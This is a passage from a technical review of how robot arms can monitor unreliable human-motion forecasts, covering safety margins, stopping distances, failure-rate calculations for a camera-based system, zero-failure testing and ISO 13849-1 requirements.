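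How much the rule helps depends on how long the false flags last. The monitor in the earlier example flagged 7.8% of good windows. If these flags were independent, three in a row would occur 0.05% of the time (0.078³). But flags come in runs, and the rule removes only the false flags that last one or two frames. If a typical false flag lasts two seconds, the rule removes almost none of them and still delays every correct alarm. An engineer should check how long false and correct flags last in held-out recordings before choosing a rule.

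A fast hand can move 16 cm during the delay between the first crossing and the third. A sensible compromise is for the arm to slow slightly at the first crossing, which does little harm if the alarm is false, and to stop fully only if the score stays high.

The robot also needs a rule for ending an alarm. If the arm slows when the spread rises above 50 mm, it might return to full speed only after the spread has stayed below 40 mm for half a second. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching, but it keeps the arm at low speed a little longer.

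### Margins, speed, worst cases and stops

The mildest response is to keep following the forecast but give the person more room. Nayak and Eskandarian (2025), in *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation*, tested this with a simulated robot among recorded pedestrians. When the robot used a single predicted path for each pedestrian, it collided with a pedestrian. When it also kept clear of the spread of predictions from an ensemble of three networks, it stayed at least 0.92 m away and took 20 seconds instead of 17.

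Wide margins can leave the robot nowhere to go. When Nayak and Eskandarian treated the edge of the spread as a strict boundary, the robot's path averaged 38.1 m, compared with 16.8 m when they used a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the robot may approach the boundary. A third method, which capped the estimated probability of a collision, got the robot to its goal in only 60% of runs. In a 3 m wide corridor with two people, the robot using this method found no way through at first and backed up, then later passed within 0.18 m of one of them. A robot arm at a crowded table could get stuck in a similar way, so a robot that widens its margins also needs a fallback for when no path is left.

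Slowing down gives the person more time to move away and shortens the arm's stopping distance. The robot also keeps working, so slowing down is a good default when alarms are often false.

If the forecast is no longer believable, the robot can ignore it and assume the worst about the person. Kedia and colleagues describe a simple version that places a sphere with a radius of one arm's length around each shoulder and treats everything inside as occupied. Another version assumes the hand can move in any direction at a fixed top speed. Holding such assumptions all the time can make the robot needlessly cautious. In the driving test, the check that assumed a hostile road user had a false-alarm rate of 23.7% at its best threshold. These assumptions are more practical as a fallback for the few seconds that an alarm lasts. A less cautious fallback would be to keep using the last forecast made before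 the alarm for a short time.

A full stop is the simplest response, but it isn't always the safest. The arm may stop with the worker's hand trapped under the gripper, and a legged robot may fall over. Stopping also adds a delay afterward, because the arm has to decide when to start again. In the stirring task, the arm restarted 456 ms sooner with Kedia and colleagues' forecaster than when it tracked the person's current position.

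All these responses have to begin early enough to prevent a collision. If an arm has moved close to a worker because it relied on the forecast, it may already be unable to stop in time when it switches to worst-case assumptions.

### How much distance does a stop need?

The protective separation distance is the gap that lets the robot stop before a person can reach it. In simplified form, it is

S = v · (t_reaction + t_stop) + robot travel + allowances

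where v is the assumed speed of the person. With v = 2.0 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 s and a stopping time of 0.3 s, the person can cover 2.0 · 0.4 = 0.80 m. Suppose the robot travels 0.25 m before it stops, and the allowances for measurement errors and for how far a hand can get into the danger zone before the sensors detect it come to 0.20 m. The total is 1.25 m.

A trusted forecast could shrink only the 0.80 m, because the robot's braking and the sensors' errors don't depend on what the person does next. The possible reduction is large because hands usually move much slower than 2.0 m/s. In the hand recordings collected to train a forecaster in *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Busellato, Cunico and colleagues, 2025), the average speed was 0.17 m/s. A hand at that speed moves 0.07 m in 0.4 s.

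Computing the forecast uses up some of the saving. The camera-based system with conformal regions described earlier takes 66 ms per forecast. If the robot has to wait for the forecast before deciding to stop, the person can cover another 2.0 · 0.066 = 0.13 m while the arm also keeps moving.

The table compares four cases. A robot travel of 0.25 m is consistent with an arm moving towards the person at 1.0 m/s and braking at a constant rate, so the other rows use the same braking.

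| Case | Person's travel | Robot's travel | Allowances | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm at 1.0 m/s, no forecast | 0.80 m | 0.25 m | 0.20 m | 1.25 m |
| The stop waits for 66 ms of computing | 0.93 m | 0.32 m | 0.20 m | 1.45 m |
| Arm slowed to 0.5 m/s, no forecast | 0.50 m | 0.09 m | 0.20 m | 0.79 m |
| 66 ms of computing and a trusted forecast that the hand moves at most 0.20 m towards the arm | 0.20 m | 0.32 m | 0.20 m | 0.72 m |

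Halving the arm's speed saves almost as much distance as the trusted forecast does, without relying on a forecast. But it slows the work, so the forecast is most valuable where the arm has to move fast.

The safety of the last row depends on the accuracy of the forecast. Suppose the arm is 0.72 m from the worker's hand when the worker suddenly reaches towards it at 2.0 m/s. The arm and hand collide after about a quarter of a second, with the arm still moving at around 0.75 m/s.

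A slow method of computing the spread can add more distance than the forecast could save. In *Integrating Uncertainty-Aware Human Motion Prediction into Graph-Based Manipulator Motion Planning*, Liu, Eltouny and colleagues (2024) used dropout to forecast the motion of a worker's arm during disassembly. Five samples took 0.29 s and twenty took 1.16 s, which correspond to 0.58 m and 2.3 m at 2.0 m/s. The extra samples changed the spread at the wrist by only 1.5%, so they settled on five. A robot can avoid the added distance if a separate distance check can stop it without waiting for the forecast.

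### Adjusting the margin without an alarm

Busellato and colleagues adjust the robot's behaviour continuously, so that no threshold divides good forecasts from bad ones. A small network predicts the position of the worker's palm over the next second, together with a variance for each coordinate. The controller then requires the distance between hand and arm to be at least

d_min + min(γ · spread, d_min)

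Only the spread along the line between the hand and the arm counts. This makes the margin somewhat task-relevant, because uncertainty about sideways movement barely affects it. The weight γ sets how much the spread increases the required distance. If d_min were 10 cm and γ were 5, a spread of 1 cm would raise the required distance to 15 cm, and a spread of 2 cm or more would raise it to 20 cm, the most the cap allows. The cap protects against forecasters that overstate their variance, but it also limits the margin when a high variance is accurate.

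A control barrier function enforces this distance. At every step, the controller searches for the command closest to the arm's planned one that keeps the clearance from shrinking too fast. The allowed rate falls as the clearance shrinks, so the arm slows gradually or steers away.

The controller applies this limit to both the hand's current position and its predicted positions. It can break the limit for either one, at a penalty, because otherwise there might be no allowed command. The penalty weight for the current position is always 100. The weight for the predicted positions falls as the spread grows, so a vague forecast has less influence on the arm. With γ = 5, however, that weight can only fall to 95, which is probably too small a drop to matter.

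In tests of the controller, a second robot made sudden upward movements with a wooden hand at up to 1.0 m/s while the controlled arm swept back and forth above it. One person then copied these movements during a handover. A violation is an intrusion of more than 10 mm into the required distance and does not necessarily involve contact.

| Controller | Violations, wooden hand (5 runs) | Time, wooden hand | Violations, person (3 runs) | Time, person |
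|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current position only | 43.0 | 5.9 s | 94.3 | 5.8 s |
| Forecast without spread | 13.3 | 6.7 s | 34.3 | 5.7 s |
| Current position and forecast, γ = 0 | 7.0 | 6.4 s | – | – |
| Spread changes the margin only | 0.8 | 6.2 s | – | – |
| Spread changes the margin and the penalty | 0.2 | 5.9 s | 2.0 | 5.3 s |

Violations fell sharply, and the task took no longer. Almost all of the gain from the spread comes from the wider margin, as expected, since the penalty changes so little.

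The test doesn't show that the margin widened at the right moments, though. Busellato and colleagues tried five values of γ, and the largest, 5, gave the fewest violations. With a weight that high, the margin may have been close to its cap much of the time. A controller that always kept twice the minimum distance might have done as well, but they didn't test one.

The tests with a person also provide limited evidence. An average of 2 violations with a standard deviation of 3.5 over three runs could mean six violations in one run and none in the others. In the same test, the arm moved at an average of 0.97 m/s with the simplest controller and 0.41 m/s with the new one, so part of the difference in violations may come from speed. The forecast-only controller is a fairer comparison because its average speed was 0.44 m/s, close to that of the new one.

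The forecaster looks well calibrated on average. At a horizon of 1 s, its 90%, 95% and 99% intervals contained 90.7%, 94.3% and 97.6% of true positions. But the true position fell outside the 99% interval more than twice as often as it should have, and these large errors are the most likely to exceed a safety margin.

Another continuous method changes the forecast instead of the margin. *RAP* (Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues, 2022) trains a forecaster to exaggerate the probability of futures that would carry a high penalty for the robot, so an ordinary planner behaves cautiously without modification. Risk can be measured as the average penalty over the worst 5% of futures. If workers reach right 5% of the time, and only those reaches get in the arm's way, the robot then plans as if every reach went right. This guards against rare events that the forecaster predicts, but it can't help if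 the training data contain no reaches to the right.

### When a missed alarm could injure someone

Whatever the threshold, some harmful forecasts will raise no alarm. Safety margins that vary continuously with the forecast's spread have the same weakness when the spread is narrow and the forecast is wrong. How serious this is depends on what the robot does when no alarm sounds.

Suppose the arm always keeps its full separation distance of 1.25 m and uses the forecast only to choose a route that makes stops less likely. If the monitor misses a bad forecast and the worker comes too close, the distance check stops the arm, which delays the job by a few seconds. Even a mediocre monitor can therefore be useful, and its threshold can be chosen based on productivity.

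Now suppose the arm comes within 0.72 m whenever there is no alarm. The person then depends on the monitor for protection, and every miss leaves them unprotected. Better ranking would reduce misses, but no monitor tested so far comes close to eliminating them.

At a shared table, the robot's arm and the person's hand often can't stay 1.25 m apart. Because a missed alarm could then injure someone, the protection has to work without the forecast, for example by limiting speed and force so that any contact is harmless.

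## How much evidence would a claim about dangerous failures need?

Engineers rate the safety functions of machines by PFH_D, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A system that relied on motion forecasts to keep a robot arm away from a worker would need such a rating. The current version of *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* calculates a PFH_D of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ for a complete camera-based system, or one dangerous failure in about 120 years of continuous operation. This is just under the researchers' target of 10⁻⁶. The statistics are careful, but the calculation combines recordings of one person with simulated encounters, so the result is weaker evidence about a real workplace than it appears.

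### From camera images to an arm that can always stop

The system takes two images of the person 25 times a second. A neural network finds 13 joints in each image and gives each joint a covariance, which describes how far off the estimate may be and in which direction. Triangulation turns the two views into 3D positions with 3D covariances. The forecaster uses the last 50 poses (2 s) and their covariances to predict the next ten (0.4 s), again with a covariance for each joint. Its average error at 0.4 s is 69 mm, compared with 57 mm for siMLPe. The safety claim can still hold with this larger error, because it depends on whether the regions around the forecast contain the joints, not on how close the forecast is.

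Conformal calibration turns each covariance into a sphere with radius

r = α · √λ_max

where λ_max is the variance in the direction in which the forecast is least certain, and α is the multiplier from held-out data. Between two predicted time steps, the radius grows at 2.0 m/s, the top speed for a human body part in the standard ISO 13855. That adds up to 8 cm over 40 ms. To cover the whole forearm, the system wraps the elbow and wrist in a capsule with the larger of the two radii plus the thickness of the limb.

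These regions go to a controller named SARA shield, described in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024). In every control cycle, the shield plans one more step towards the robot's goal, followed by a braking manoeuvre along the same path. It then checks whether the arm could touch any region the person might occupy before the arm stops. If the path is clear, the arm takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the braking manoeuvre from the last plan that passed the check. At the shared table, an arm that needs 0.3 s to stop can take its next step only if its path avoids the worker's regions throughout the step and the stop. Because the arm starts at rest, it always has a checked way to stop.

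The shield can also permit contact when the arm's kinetic energy is too low to injure anyone, but the failure-rate calculation uses the stricter rule that forbids contact. In either mode, the proof holds only while the person stays inside the regions. Thumm and colleagues assume a known limit on the error and delay of the pose measurement, and used a motion-tracking system to meet it. Forecasts from camera images have a probability instead of a limit, so the combined system needs a failure rate.

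### How the system recognises unfamiliar inputs

The system's two detectors, one for the camera image and one for the pose history, use a score that Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024) developed in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*. The idea is that training fixes some combinations of a network's weights and leaves others almost free, because changing them hardly affects the outputs on the training data. If the output for a new input depends strongly on the free combinations, that output is partly arbitrary. The score measures this dependence:

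score(x) = ‖J(x)‖² − ‖J(x)U‖²

J(x) lists how much a slight change in each weight would change each output. The columns of U are the k directions in weight space to which the outputs on the training data are most sensitive. Suppose a network has one output and two weights, and the training data fix only the first weight. An input with J = (3, 1) has a total sensitivity of 3² + 1² = 10, of which 9 lies in the fixed direction, so its score is the remaining 1. An input with J = (1, 3) has the same total but a score of 9. SPARC's κ is based on a similar idea but uses only the last layer's weights.

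The practical difficulty is storing U, which has 400 million entries for a network with 4 million weights and k = 100. The Lanczos algorithm finds the directions one at a time. They should be at right angles to each other, but rounding errors gradually change the angles, and the usual correction requires keeping all the directions in memory. Miani and colleagues compress each direction with a random projection, called a sketch, as soon as they have it, and then restore the right angles among the compressed versions. They prove that, with high probability, this changes the score only slightly. With sketches of 10,000 numbers each, the example requires storing about 5 million numbers instead of 400 million. The computing time still grows with the number of outputs, so the camera-based system adds a random layer that reduces the outputs to eight.

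In their own tests on image classifiers, Miani and colleagues found that the score beat other methods that used the same amount of memory on most pairs of datasets, but its performance varied widely. The AUROC was 0.95 for telling photographs of food from the faces the network was trained on, and 0.54 for telling apart two collections of small everyday photographs. For a small network trained on handwritten digits and then shown clothing, it was 0.26, so the unfamiliar images usually had the lower scores. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), which describes the same detector, also predicts that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar data will overlap.

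Each forecast needs 50 poses in a row, so false flags could block most forecasts if the system simply discarded flagged poses. If the image detector flagged 5% of frames independently, 92% of histories would contain at least one flagged pose (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The system therefore replaces a flagged pose with the one it had predicted for that moment. It accepts a new forecast if the last three poses came from real images rather than predictions and the motion detector raises no flag. Otherwise, it keeps using the previous forecast, which runs out after ten frames.

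On the Human3.6M test recordings, this reduced the share of unusable histories from 16.6% to 12.6% and raised the average error by only 1.9%. The 16.6% is far below 92%, probably because flags tend to occur at consecutive time steps. Even with the replacement, a quarter of the time steps had no valid new forecast. The researchers acknowledge that the conformal guarantee does not cover reused forecasts. They also exclude flagged windows when calculating the failure rate, so they do not test what the robot would do with an old forecast.

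### Multiplying three factors

Because a wrong forecast often endangers nobody, the researchers split the hourly rate into three factors:

PFH_D = N × P(F) × P(D | F)

N is the number of verification cycles in an hour. F is a prediction failure, in which at least one joint leaves its region at any time step. D is a dangerous failure, in which the arm touches the person even though the shield approved the motion. D cannot happen without F, because the shield approves only motions that avoid every region.

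The shield runs every 4 ms, so N = 3,600/0.004 = 900,000. For P(F), the researchers tested the forecasts on the recordings of one Human3.6M actor and found 436 failures. For P(D | F), they took these failed forecasts and placed them around a simulated robot at random positions and orientations, while the robot was at a random point in a recorded pick-and-place motion. They ran 265 billion placements, about 600 million for each failed forecast, and four of them led to a dangerous failure. The reported rate is then

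900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ = 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

Four failures in 265 billion placements is a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, but the calculation uses a value about five times as high to allow for luck. This value is the Clopper–Pearson upper limit, the largest true probability at which four or fewer failures would still occur with a chosen small chance ε. The researchers want 99.999% confidence in the final figure and split the remaining 0.001% equally between P(F) and P(D | F), so ε is 0.0005% for each. At that level, four observed failures are compatible with up to 21.5 expected ones, and 21.5/(2.65 × 10¹¹) = 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹.

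The 0.013 must also be an upper limit on the share of failed forecasts, not the observed share. A comparison method in the same test left five joint positions in a million outside their regions. Each forecast has 130 positions, so at most 0.065% of that method's forecasts can have failed, but its published P(F) is 0.29%. The main method's observed failure rate is therefore also lower than 1.3%, or one forecast in 77.

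### Correcting for overlapping windows

Because neighbouring windows overlap, 436 failed windows are much weaker evidence than 436 separate failures. To correct for this, the researchers replace the number of windows with an effective sample size:

N_eff = (number of windows) / (2 · L), where L = 1 + 2 · Σ ρₗ

Here ρₗ is the correlation between a failure in one window and a failure l windows later. If failures are rare and always come in runs of 15 windows, L is 15. The extra factor of two is there because the original recordings, at 50 frames a second, are split into two series of 25 frames a second, which gives two almost identical copies of each movement.

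A rough reconstruction shows how much the correction for dependence between windows matters. The test actor's recordings last about 32 minutes, which would give around 90,000 windows, so 436 failures would be about 0.5% of them. If all the windows were independent, the upper limit on P(F) would be 0.6%. With L = 15, the effective sample shrinks to 3,000 windows with 14.5 failures, and the limit rises to the published 1.3%. The true values may differ, but a correction of this size is plausible. Without it, PFH_D would look less than half as large.

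The correction accounts only for similarity between windows that are close in time. All 90,000 windows also show the same person in the same studio, and autocorrelation within one person's recordings cannot measure how much another person would differ.

The final figure is also so close to the target that a fifth dangerous placement would have raised it to 1.03 × 10⁻⁶, above the target. Testing ten times as many placements, with the same rate of dangerous ones, would lower it to about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ without any new recordings of people. A confidence level of 99.999% may therefore sound more reassuring than it should, because it applies to random placements of a fixed set of failures.

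### Larger regions and fewer dangerous failures

The researchers ran the same calculation for four ways of drawing the regions. The radii in this table come from the published volumes. The worst-case model lets each joint move in any direction at 2.0 m/s from its last estimated position.

| Regions | Median radius | Radius at the 95th percentile | Upper limit on P(F) | Dangerous placements | PFH_D |
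|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, no conformal step | 14 cm | 35 cm | 18% | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |
| One multiplier per joint and time step | 28 cm | 54 cm | 1.3% | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One multiplier for the whole motion | 46 cm | 115 cm | 0.046% | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Worst-case speed | 55 cm | 92 cm | 0.29% | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

Using the forecaster's own spread with a bell curve would mean a dangerous failure every 62 hours, about 17,000 times as often as with the conformal step. The upper limit on prediction failures is only 14 times as high, and the rest of the increase comes from P(D | F), whose upper limit is about 1,200 times as high. In the same number of placements, failed forecasts with bell-curve regions led to contact about 6,000 times as often, so the observed difference is even larger. A plausible reason is that joints leave the small regions by a wider margin, so the shield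 lets the arm come much too close.

The worst-case model has about a sixth of the main method's failure rate, but the median volume of its regions is 7.6 times as large. Larger regions mean more stops at a crowded table, so the learned forecast allows closer cooperation but has a higher failure rate. The single multiplier for the whole motion gives a smaller median region and a lower PFH_D than the worst-case model. However, its largest regions are bigger, and a robot would stop for long periods whenever the forecaster was very uncertain.

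These comparisons also favour the worst-case model, because the researchers excluded movements faster than 2.0 m/s. In the remaining data, nobody breaks the model's assumption about speed, so it can fail only when the camera system misjudges where a joint is at the start. (Its published factors multiply to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ and not 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, but this doesn't change the order of the methods.)

### What the detectors contributed

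The two detectors recognised tigers and shuffled motion almost perfectly, but on the test actor's recordings they removed only 2 of the 436 prediction failures. The upper limit on P(F) was 1.3% with and without the filter, and PFH_D rose slightly, from 9.48 to 9.50 × 10⁻⁷. The windows the detectors removed were therefore no more likely to fail than the windows they kept.

The detectors could still be useful, because the recordings come from the same studio as the training data and so contain few of the anomalies they could catch. The researchers argue that the filter could be crucial in other settings, which is reasonable, but they have not tested it on anomalies milder than a tiger. A useful test would include a smeared lens, low sun through a window, a colleague walking behind the worker, and protective clothing, and would count how many of the resulting prediction failures the detectors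 flag. Until such a test is done, any PFH_D claimed for the system depends almost entirely on the size of its regions.

### Gaps between the calculation and a workplace

The most serious gap is that all the failures come from one person. The 436 failed windows may represent only about 15 separate movements, and all four dangerous placements could come from just one of those movements. Another worker might move more abruptly and cause ten times as many prediction failures, which would raise PFH_D to about 10⁻⁵ even if each failure were no worse. If that worker's hand also left its region by 40 cm instead of 4 cm, P(D | F) could be many times higher, and the 265 billion placements do not rule this out.

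More recordings of the same actor would help little. In the reconstruction above, ten times as much independent motion with the same failure rate would lower the limit on P(F) only from 1.3% to 0.7%. Recordings of many more people would help far more, provided none of their data was used for training or calibration. The researchers also call for a larger and more diverse set of motion data.

Another weakness is that random placement treats the person's movement as independent of the robot's. At a shared table, a worker reaches towards the same frame that the arm is approaching, and may snatch a hand back because the arm moved. Prediction failures could therefore happen most often where they are most dangerous. Researchers could test this by recording people working beside a real arm and replaying each failed forecast where it happened. A few hundred hours of such recordings could also show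 whether random placement overstates the danger, since people who know a robot well may keep out of its way.

The calculation also assumes a certain amount of time spent near the robot. The simulated person is always within 10 m of the robot and stands in its path for 2.3 minutes of every hour. A worker who spends half of every hour in the arm's path has 13 times that exposure, and if the failure rate rises in proportion, PFH_D becomes 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. This gap is the easiest to close, because an engineer can measure the exposure at a workstation and recalculate the rate.

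Removing movements faster than 2.0 m/s probably makes the result look better too. An earlier version of the paper assumed a top speed of 1.6 m/s and found that 2.1% of joint positions fell outside the worst-case regions. Its conformal regions, calibrated for 99%, contained 98.25% of positions, and the researchers took this to mean that the test recordings had faster movements than the calibration recordings. A fair test would keep the fast movements and add recordings of people who stumble, catch a falling part or pull back in alarm. It would also need an estimate of how often such movements happen in ordinary work, because recordings collected deliberately would include too many of them.

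Finally, the system has a single channel, so one fault, such as a loose camera or a software error, can spoil the pose, the forecast, the regions and both detectors at once. PFH_D as calculated here leaves out such faults, because it counts only the forecasts that fail when everything works as designed. The researchers acknowledge that their system cannot by itself meet a fault-tolerant design category, and they leave guarantees on its response time to future work. The remedy is a second, independent way to detect the person and tests in which engineers deliberately block a camera, freeze an image or delay a message, rather than more motion data.

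In *KoARob*, Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif show what some of this redundancy can achieve. Their robot places returned parcels on a table while a worker inspects them, and five stereo cameras watch the worker. They tested three pose detectors with different designs on 1,100 labelled images of ten people. No single detector placed every joint within 50 cm of its true position, but when they merged all the outputs, every joint had a detection within 30 cm. However, about 12% of the merged detections were more than 50 cm from the true joint, so the robot would sometimes stop for a hand that wasn't there. The merged detectors still feed into a single channel, and Bermuth and colleagues rate the design in the most basic category.

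### How many trials without a failure?

The most direct evidence would be a long period of real operation in which nothing goes wrong. In a live test of the camera-based system with a robot arm and a depth camera, the arm always stopped before the person could reach it, but the paper gives no number of trials, so the result can't be used to estimate how rare failures are.

If the true probability of failure is p, then n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence follows from

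(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (2010) gives a short derivation. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. The table applies the same reasoning to a robot.

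| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials without a failure | What this would take |
|---|---|---|
| At most one forecast in 10,000 leaves its regions | 30,000 independent forecasts | At least 20 hours of motion, in 2.4 s windows that don't overlap |
| The system works for at least 95% of workers | 59 workers | People whose data played no part in training or calibration |
| At most 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour | 3 million hours | 340 years with one robot, or 18 months with 1,000 robots that each work 2,000 hours a year |

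At the 99.999% confidence used for the camera-based system, the last claim would need 11.5 million hours of observation. Nobody can run such a test before putting a robot into service, so splitting the rate into factors is sensible. But this replaces millions of hours of observation with half an hour of recorded motion and a set of assumptions about people and workplaces. When the rule is applied to the number of workers, a single test person (n = 1) gives p = 0.95, so even a perfect result would be compatible with a system that fails for 95% of people.

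In the KoARob test, the limit depends on what counts as a trial. The system missed no joints in 1,100 images, so the rule gives an upper limit of 0.27% on the share of images with a miss. But the labelled sequences have ten images a second, so there are far fewer than 1,100 independent trials. If each person counts as one trial, the system succeeded in all ten but could still miss joints for up to 26% of people. Bermuth and colleagues write that their system would need a much longer test phase. They propose running it in real factories, in jobs that carry no serious risk of injury or where other sensors protect the workers.

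Even after a test without failures, the best estimate of the failure probability is above zero. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a common way to estimate it, which starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After f failures in n trials, the estimate is (f + 1)/(n + 2). For 1,100 independent trials without a failure, this is 0.09%, about a third of the limit from the rule of three.

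Both calculations assume that every trial has the same probability of failure. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) makes this assumption for convenience, but it is a poor fit for a worker's day. If a worker drops a part once a week, 20 hours of motion may include no dropped parts, and 30,000 successful forecasts of ordinary reaches would provide no evidence about forecasts of the twist under the table. An engineer has to test such rare events separately, then weight the results by how often each event occurs in use.

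After a failure during the test, the engineer will probably retrain the forecaster on the movement that caused it and be tempted to restart the count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) discusses a more cautious rule, which keeps the failure in the count and assumes that the fix changed nothing. By a simple binomial calculation, a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 would then need about 47,000 trials in total, compared with 30,000 for a test without a failure. The cautious rule seems right for a learned forecaster, because retraining on one movement can make its forecasts of other movements worse.

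## What do safety standards and machinery law ask of such a monitor?

ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, requires more than a proven failure rate before a monitor can be used to protect people. It also sets requirements for how a system is built, how it detects its own faults and how its software is developed. Most of these are hard to meet when the monitor shares a camera and a network with its forecaster. This matters less if something else protects the worker.

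### Five performance levels

The standard applies to safety functions, such as stopping the arm when a hand comes too close. Each function has a performance level from a (the lowest) to e, and each level corresponds to a range of PFH_D. The ranges below come from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, and the last column converts them into years of continuous operation.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One dangerous failure in |
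|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The current edition, from 2023, shortens the abbreviation to PFH and uses the term "frequency" instead of "probability". According to *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), the change has no technical consequences.

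A risk assessment determines the required level from how severe an injury could be, how often and for how long people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. The 2023 edition treats avoidance as scarcely possible if the hazard arises too quickly, leaves no room to move away or is hard to notice. An arm that swings towards a worker because of a wrong forecast could meet the first condition, and perhaps all three.

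Robots that share a workspace with people commonly need level d, according to *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*. That paper relies on a 2021 version of ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, and on the 2010 edition of ISO 13855. ISO 10218 now has a 2025 edition, which an engineer should use to find the level required for a new robot.

### What a calculated rate leaves out

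Engineers usually don't measure PFH directly. DGUV's *Performance Level Calculator* derives it from the reliability of the components, the system's category and how well the system detects its own faults. This works for relays and sensors, which wear out. But a forecaster can predict the wrong reach without any component failing, so no data sheet lists a mean time to failure for such errors. Estimating their rate from recorded motion is a reasonable substitute, but the result is hard to combine with the rest of the calculation.

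The failure rates of all the parts that perform a safety function add up. The 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ calculated for the camera-based system covers only wrong forecasts. To keep the total below 10⁻⁶, the cameras, the computer and the arm's brakes must together contribute less than 0.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even a robot controller at the best end of level d contributes 10⁻⁷, which would push the total over the limit.

The same figure assumes that the person is in the arm's path for only 2.3 minutes of every hour. But short exposure can already lower the required level in the risk assessment, so an assessor might object that the exposure is being counted twice. The engineer could reply that a broken relay stays broken until somebody needs it, while a wrong forecast lasts a fraction of a second and harms nobody if no one is near. That seems fair, but the engineer would need the assessor's agreement beforehand.

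The usual formulas also assume constant failure rates, according to iTeh's *Safety of machinery*, which describes ISO/TR 13849-3:2026, a new guide to the calculation. But a forecaster's failure rate may change whenever a different worker starts a shift.

### Redundancy and fault detection

The categories describe what happens when something fails. This table is a shortened version of one in DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e*, which explains the previous edition of the standard.

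| Category | Main protection against faults | Required fault detection | Measures against common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Sound basic design | None | No |
| 1 | Well-tried components | None | No |
| 2 | Regular tests | Low to medium | Yes |
| 3 | One fault does not disable the function | Low to medium | Yes |
| 4 | Neither one fault nor a build-up of undetected faults disables the function | High | Yes |

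Suppose the monitor computes its score from the forecaster's own features, and the camera freezes while the worker's hand rests on the table. The forecaster keeps predicting a resting hand, and the score stays low because the features look familiar. A single fault has disabled both the forecaster and the monitor, so this design can't meet Category 3. It can't meet Category 1 either, because the 2023 edition does not count complex components as well-tried.

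Category 2 looks more promising. The camera, forecaster and brakes would form the functional channel, and the monitor would be part of the test channel that checks it. The tests must run at least 100 times as often as the safety function is needed, or run when it is needed and still prevent the hazard. If a hand gets in the arm's way once a minute, the first option requires a test at least every 0.6 seconds, which is easily met by a monitor that computes a score 25 times a second.

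The harder requirement is diagnostic coverage, the rate of detected dangerous failures divided by the rate of all dangerous failures. Keyence's *PL Parameters* classifies coverage below 60% as none, 60–90% as low, 90–99% as medium and anything higher as high. Category 2 needs at least 60%, and DGUV stresses that the tests must cover every part of the channel, including its input and output.

A monitor's recall isn't the same quantity, because it counts bad forecasts and not faults in equipment, but the comparison is sobering: recall was 30% in the earlier worked example and 0.5% for the detectors in the camera-based system. If coverage is the share c of dangerous failures that the tests catch in time, the remaining rate is

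remaining rate = (1 − c) · original rate

Reducing a rate of 10⁻⁵ to less than 10⁻⁶ therefore requires coverage above 90%, while 30% coverage reduces it only to 7 × 10⁻⁶. Even a monitor with perfect recall would not test the brakes, so the engineer would have to add a brake test, along with a way to detect a frozen image, such as a blinking light in the camera's view.

### One cause, two failures

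Suppose the forecaster and the monitor each fail in one hour out of 1,000. If the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in a million hours. If a tenth of each one's failures affect both, they fail together about once in 10,000 hours, a hundred times as often. A shared camera and network can easily create that much dependence, since a dirty lens, an overheated processor or an unfamiliar movement may affect both.

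Categories 2 to 4 therefore require measures against common causes. The standard has a points system for eight typical measures, and a design needs at least 65 of 100 points. *Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2022), the final draft of the current edition, includes separation and diversity among its headings. A monitor that is another output of the forecaster's network provides neither. A separate network trained on other recordings would be more diverse but would still depend on the camera. A laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest object would remove most of the dependence, but the scanner would then provide most of the protection.

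### Faults that were there from the start

Systematic faults are built into a design, so every copy has them. A forecaster's learned mistakes are systematic faults, so a second computer running the same network would make the same mistakes at the same moment.

To guard against such faults, the 2023 edition requires a functional safety plan that sets out who does what, from the first specification to later modifications. Developers write software in stages and check the result of each stage against the one before. For a neural network, it's hard to say what the first stage should contain. "Predict the worker's hand" is too vague to check against, and in practice the choice of recordings determines much of the specification. DGUV notes that the software chapter contains no specific requirements for AI. ISO and IEC are dealing with functional safety and AI separately, in the technical report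 ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor.

The specification of a safety function must also name the event that triggers it, the reaction, the permitted response time and the conditions for restarting. A tester can use a dummy hand to trigger "a hand comes within 50 cm", but can't do the same for "the forecast is probably wrong", because nobody can observe that at the time. The engineer could instead specify "the score exceeds 0.8", and a tester could confirm that the arm slows whenever this happens. But this test would show only that the alarm is connected to the arm, and the engineer would still need separate evidence that a high score means danger.

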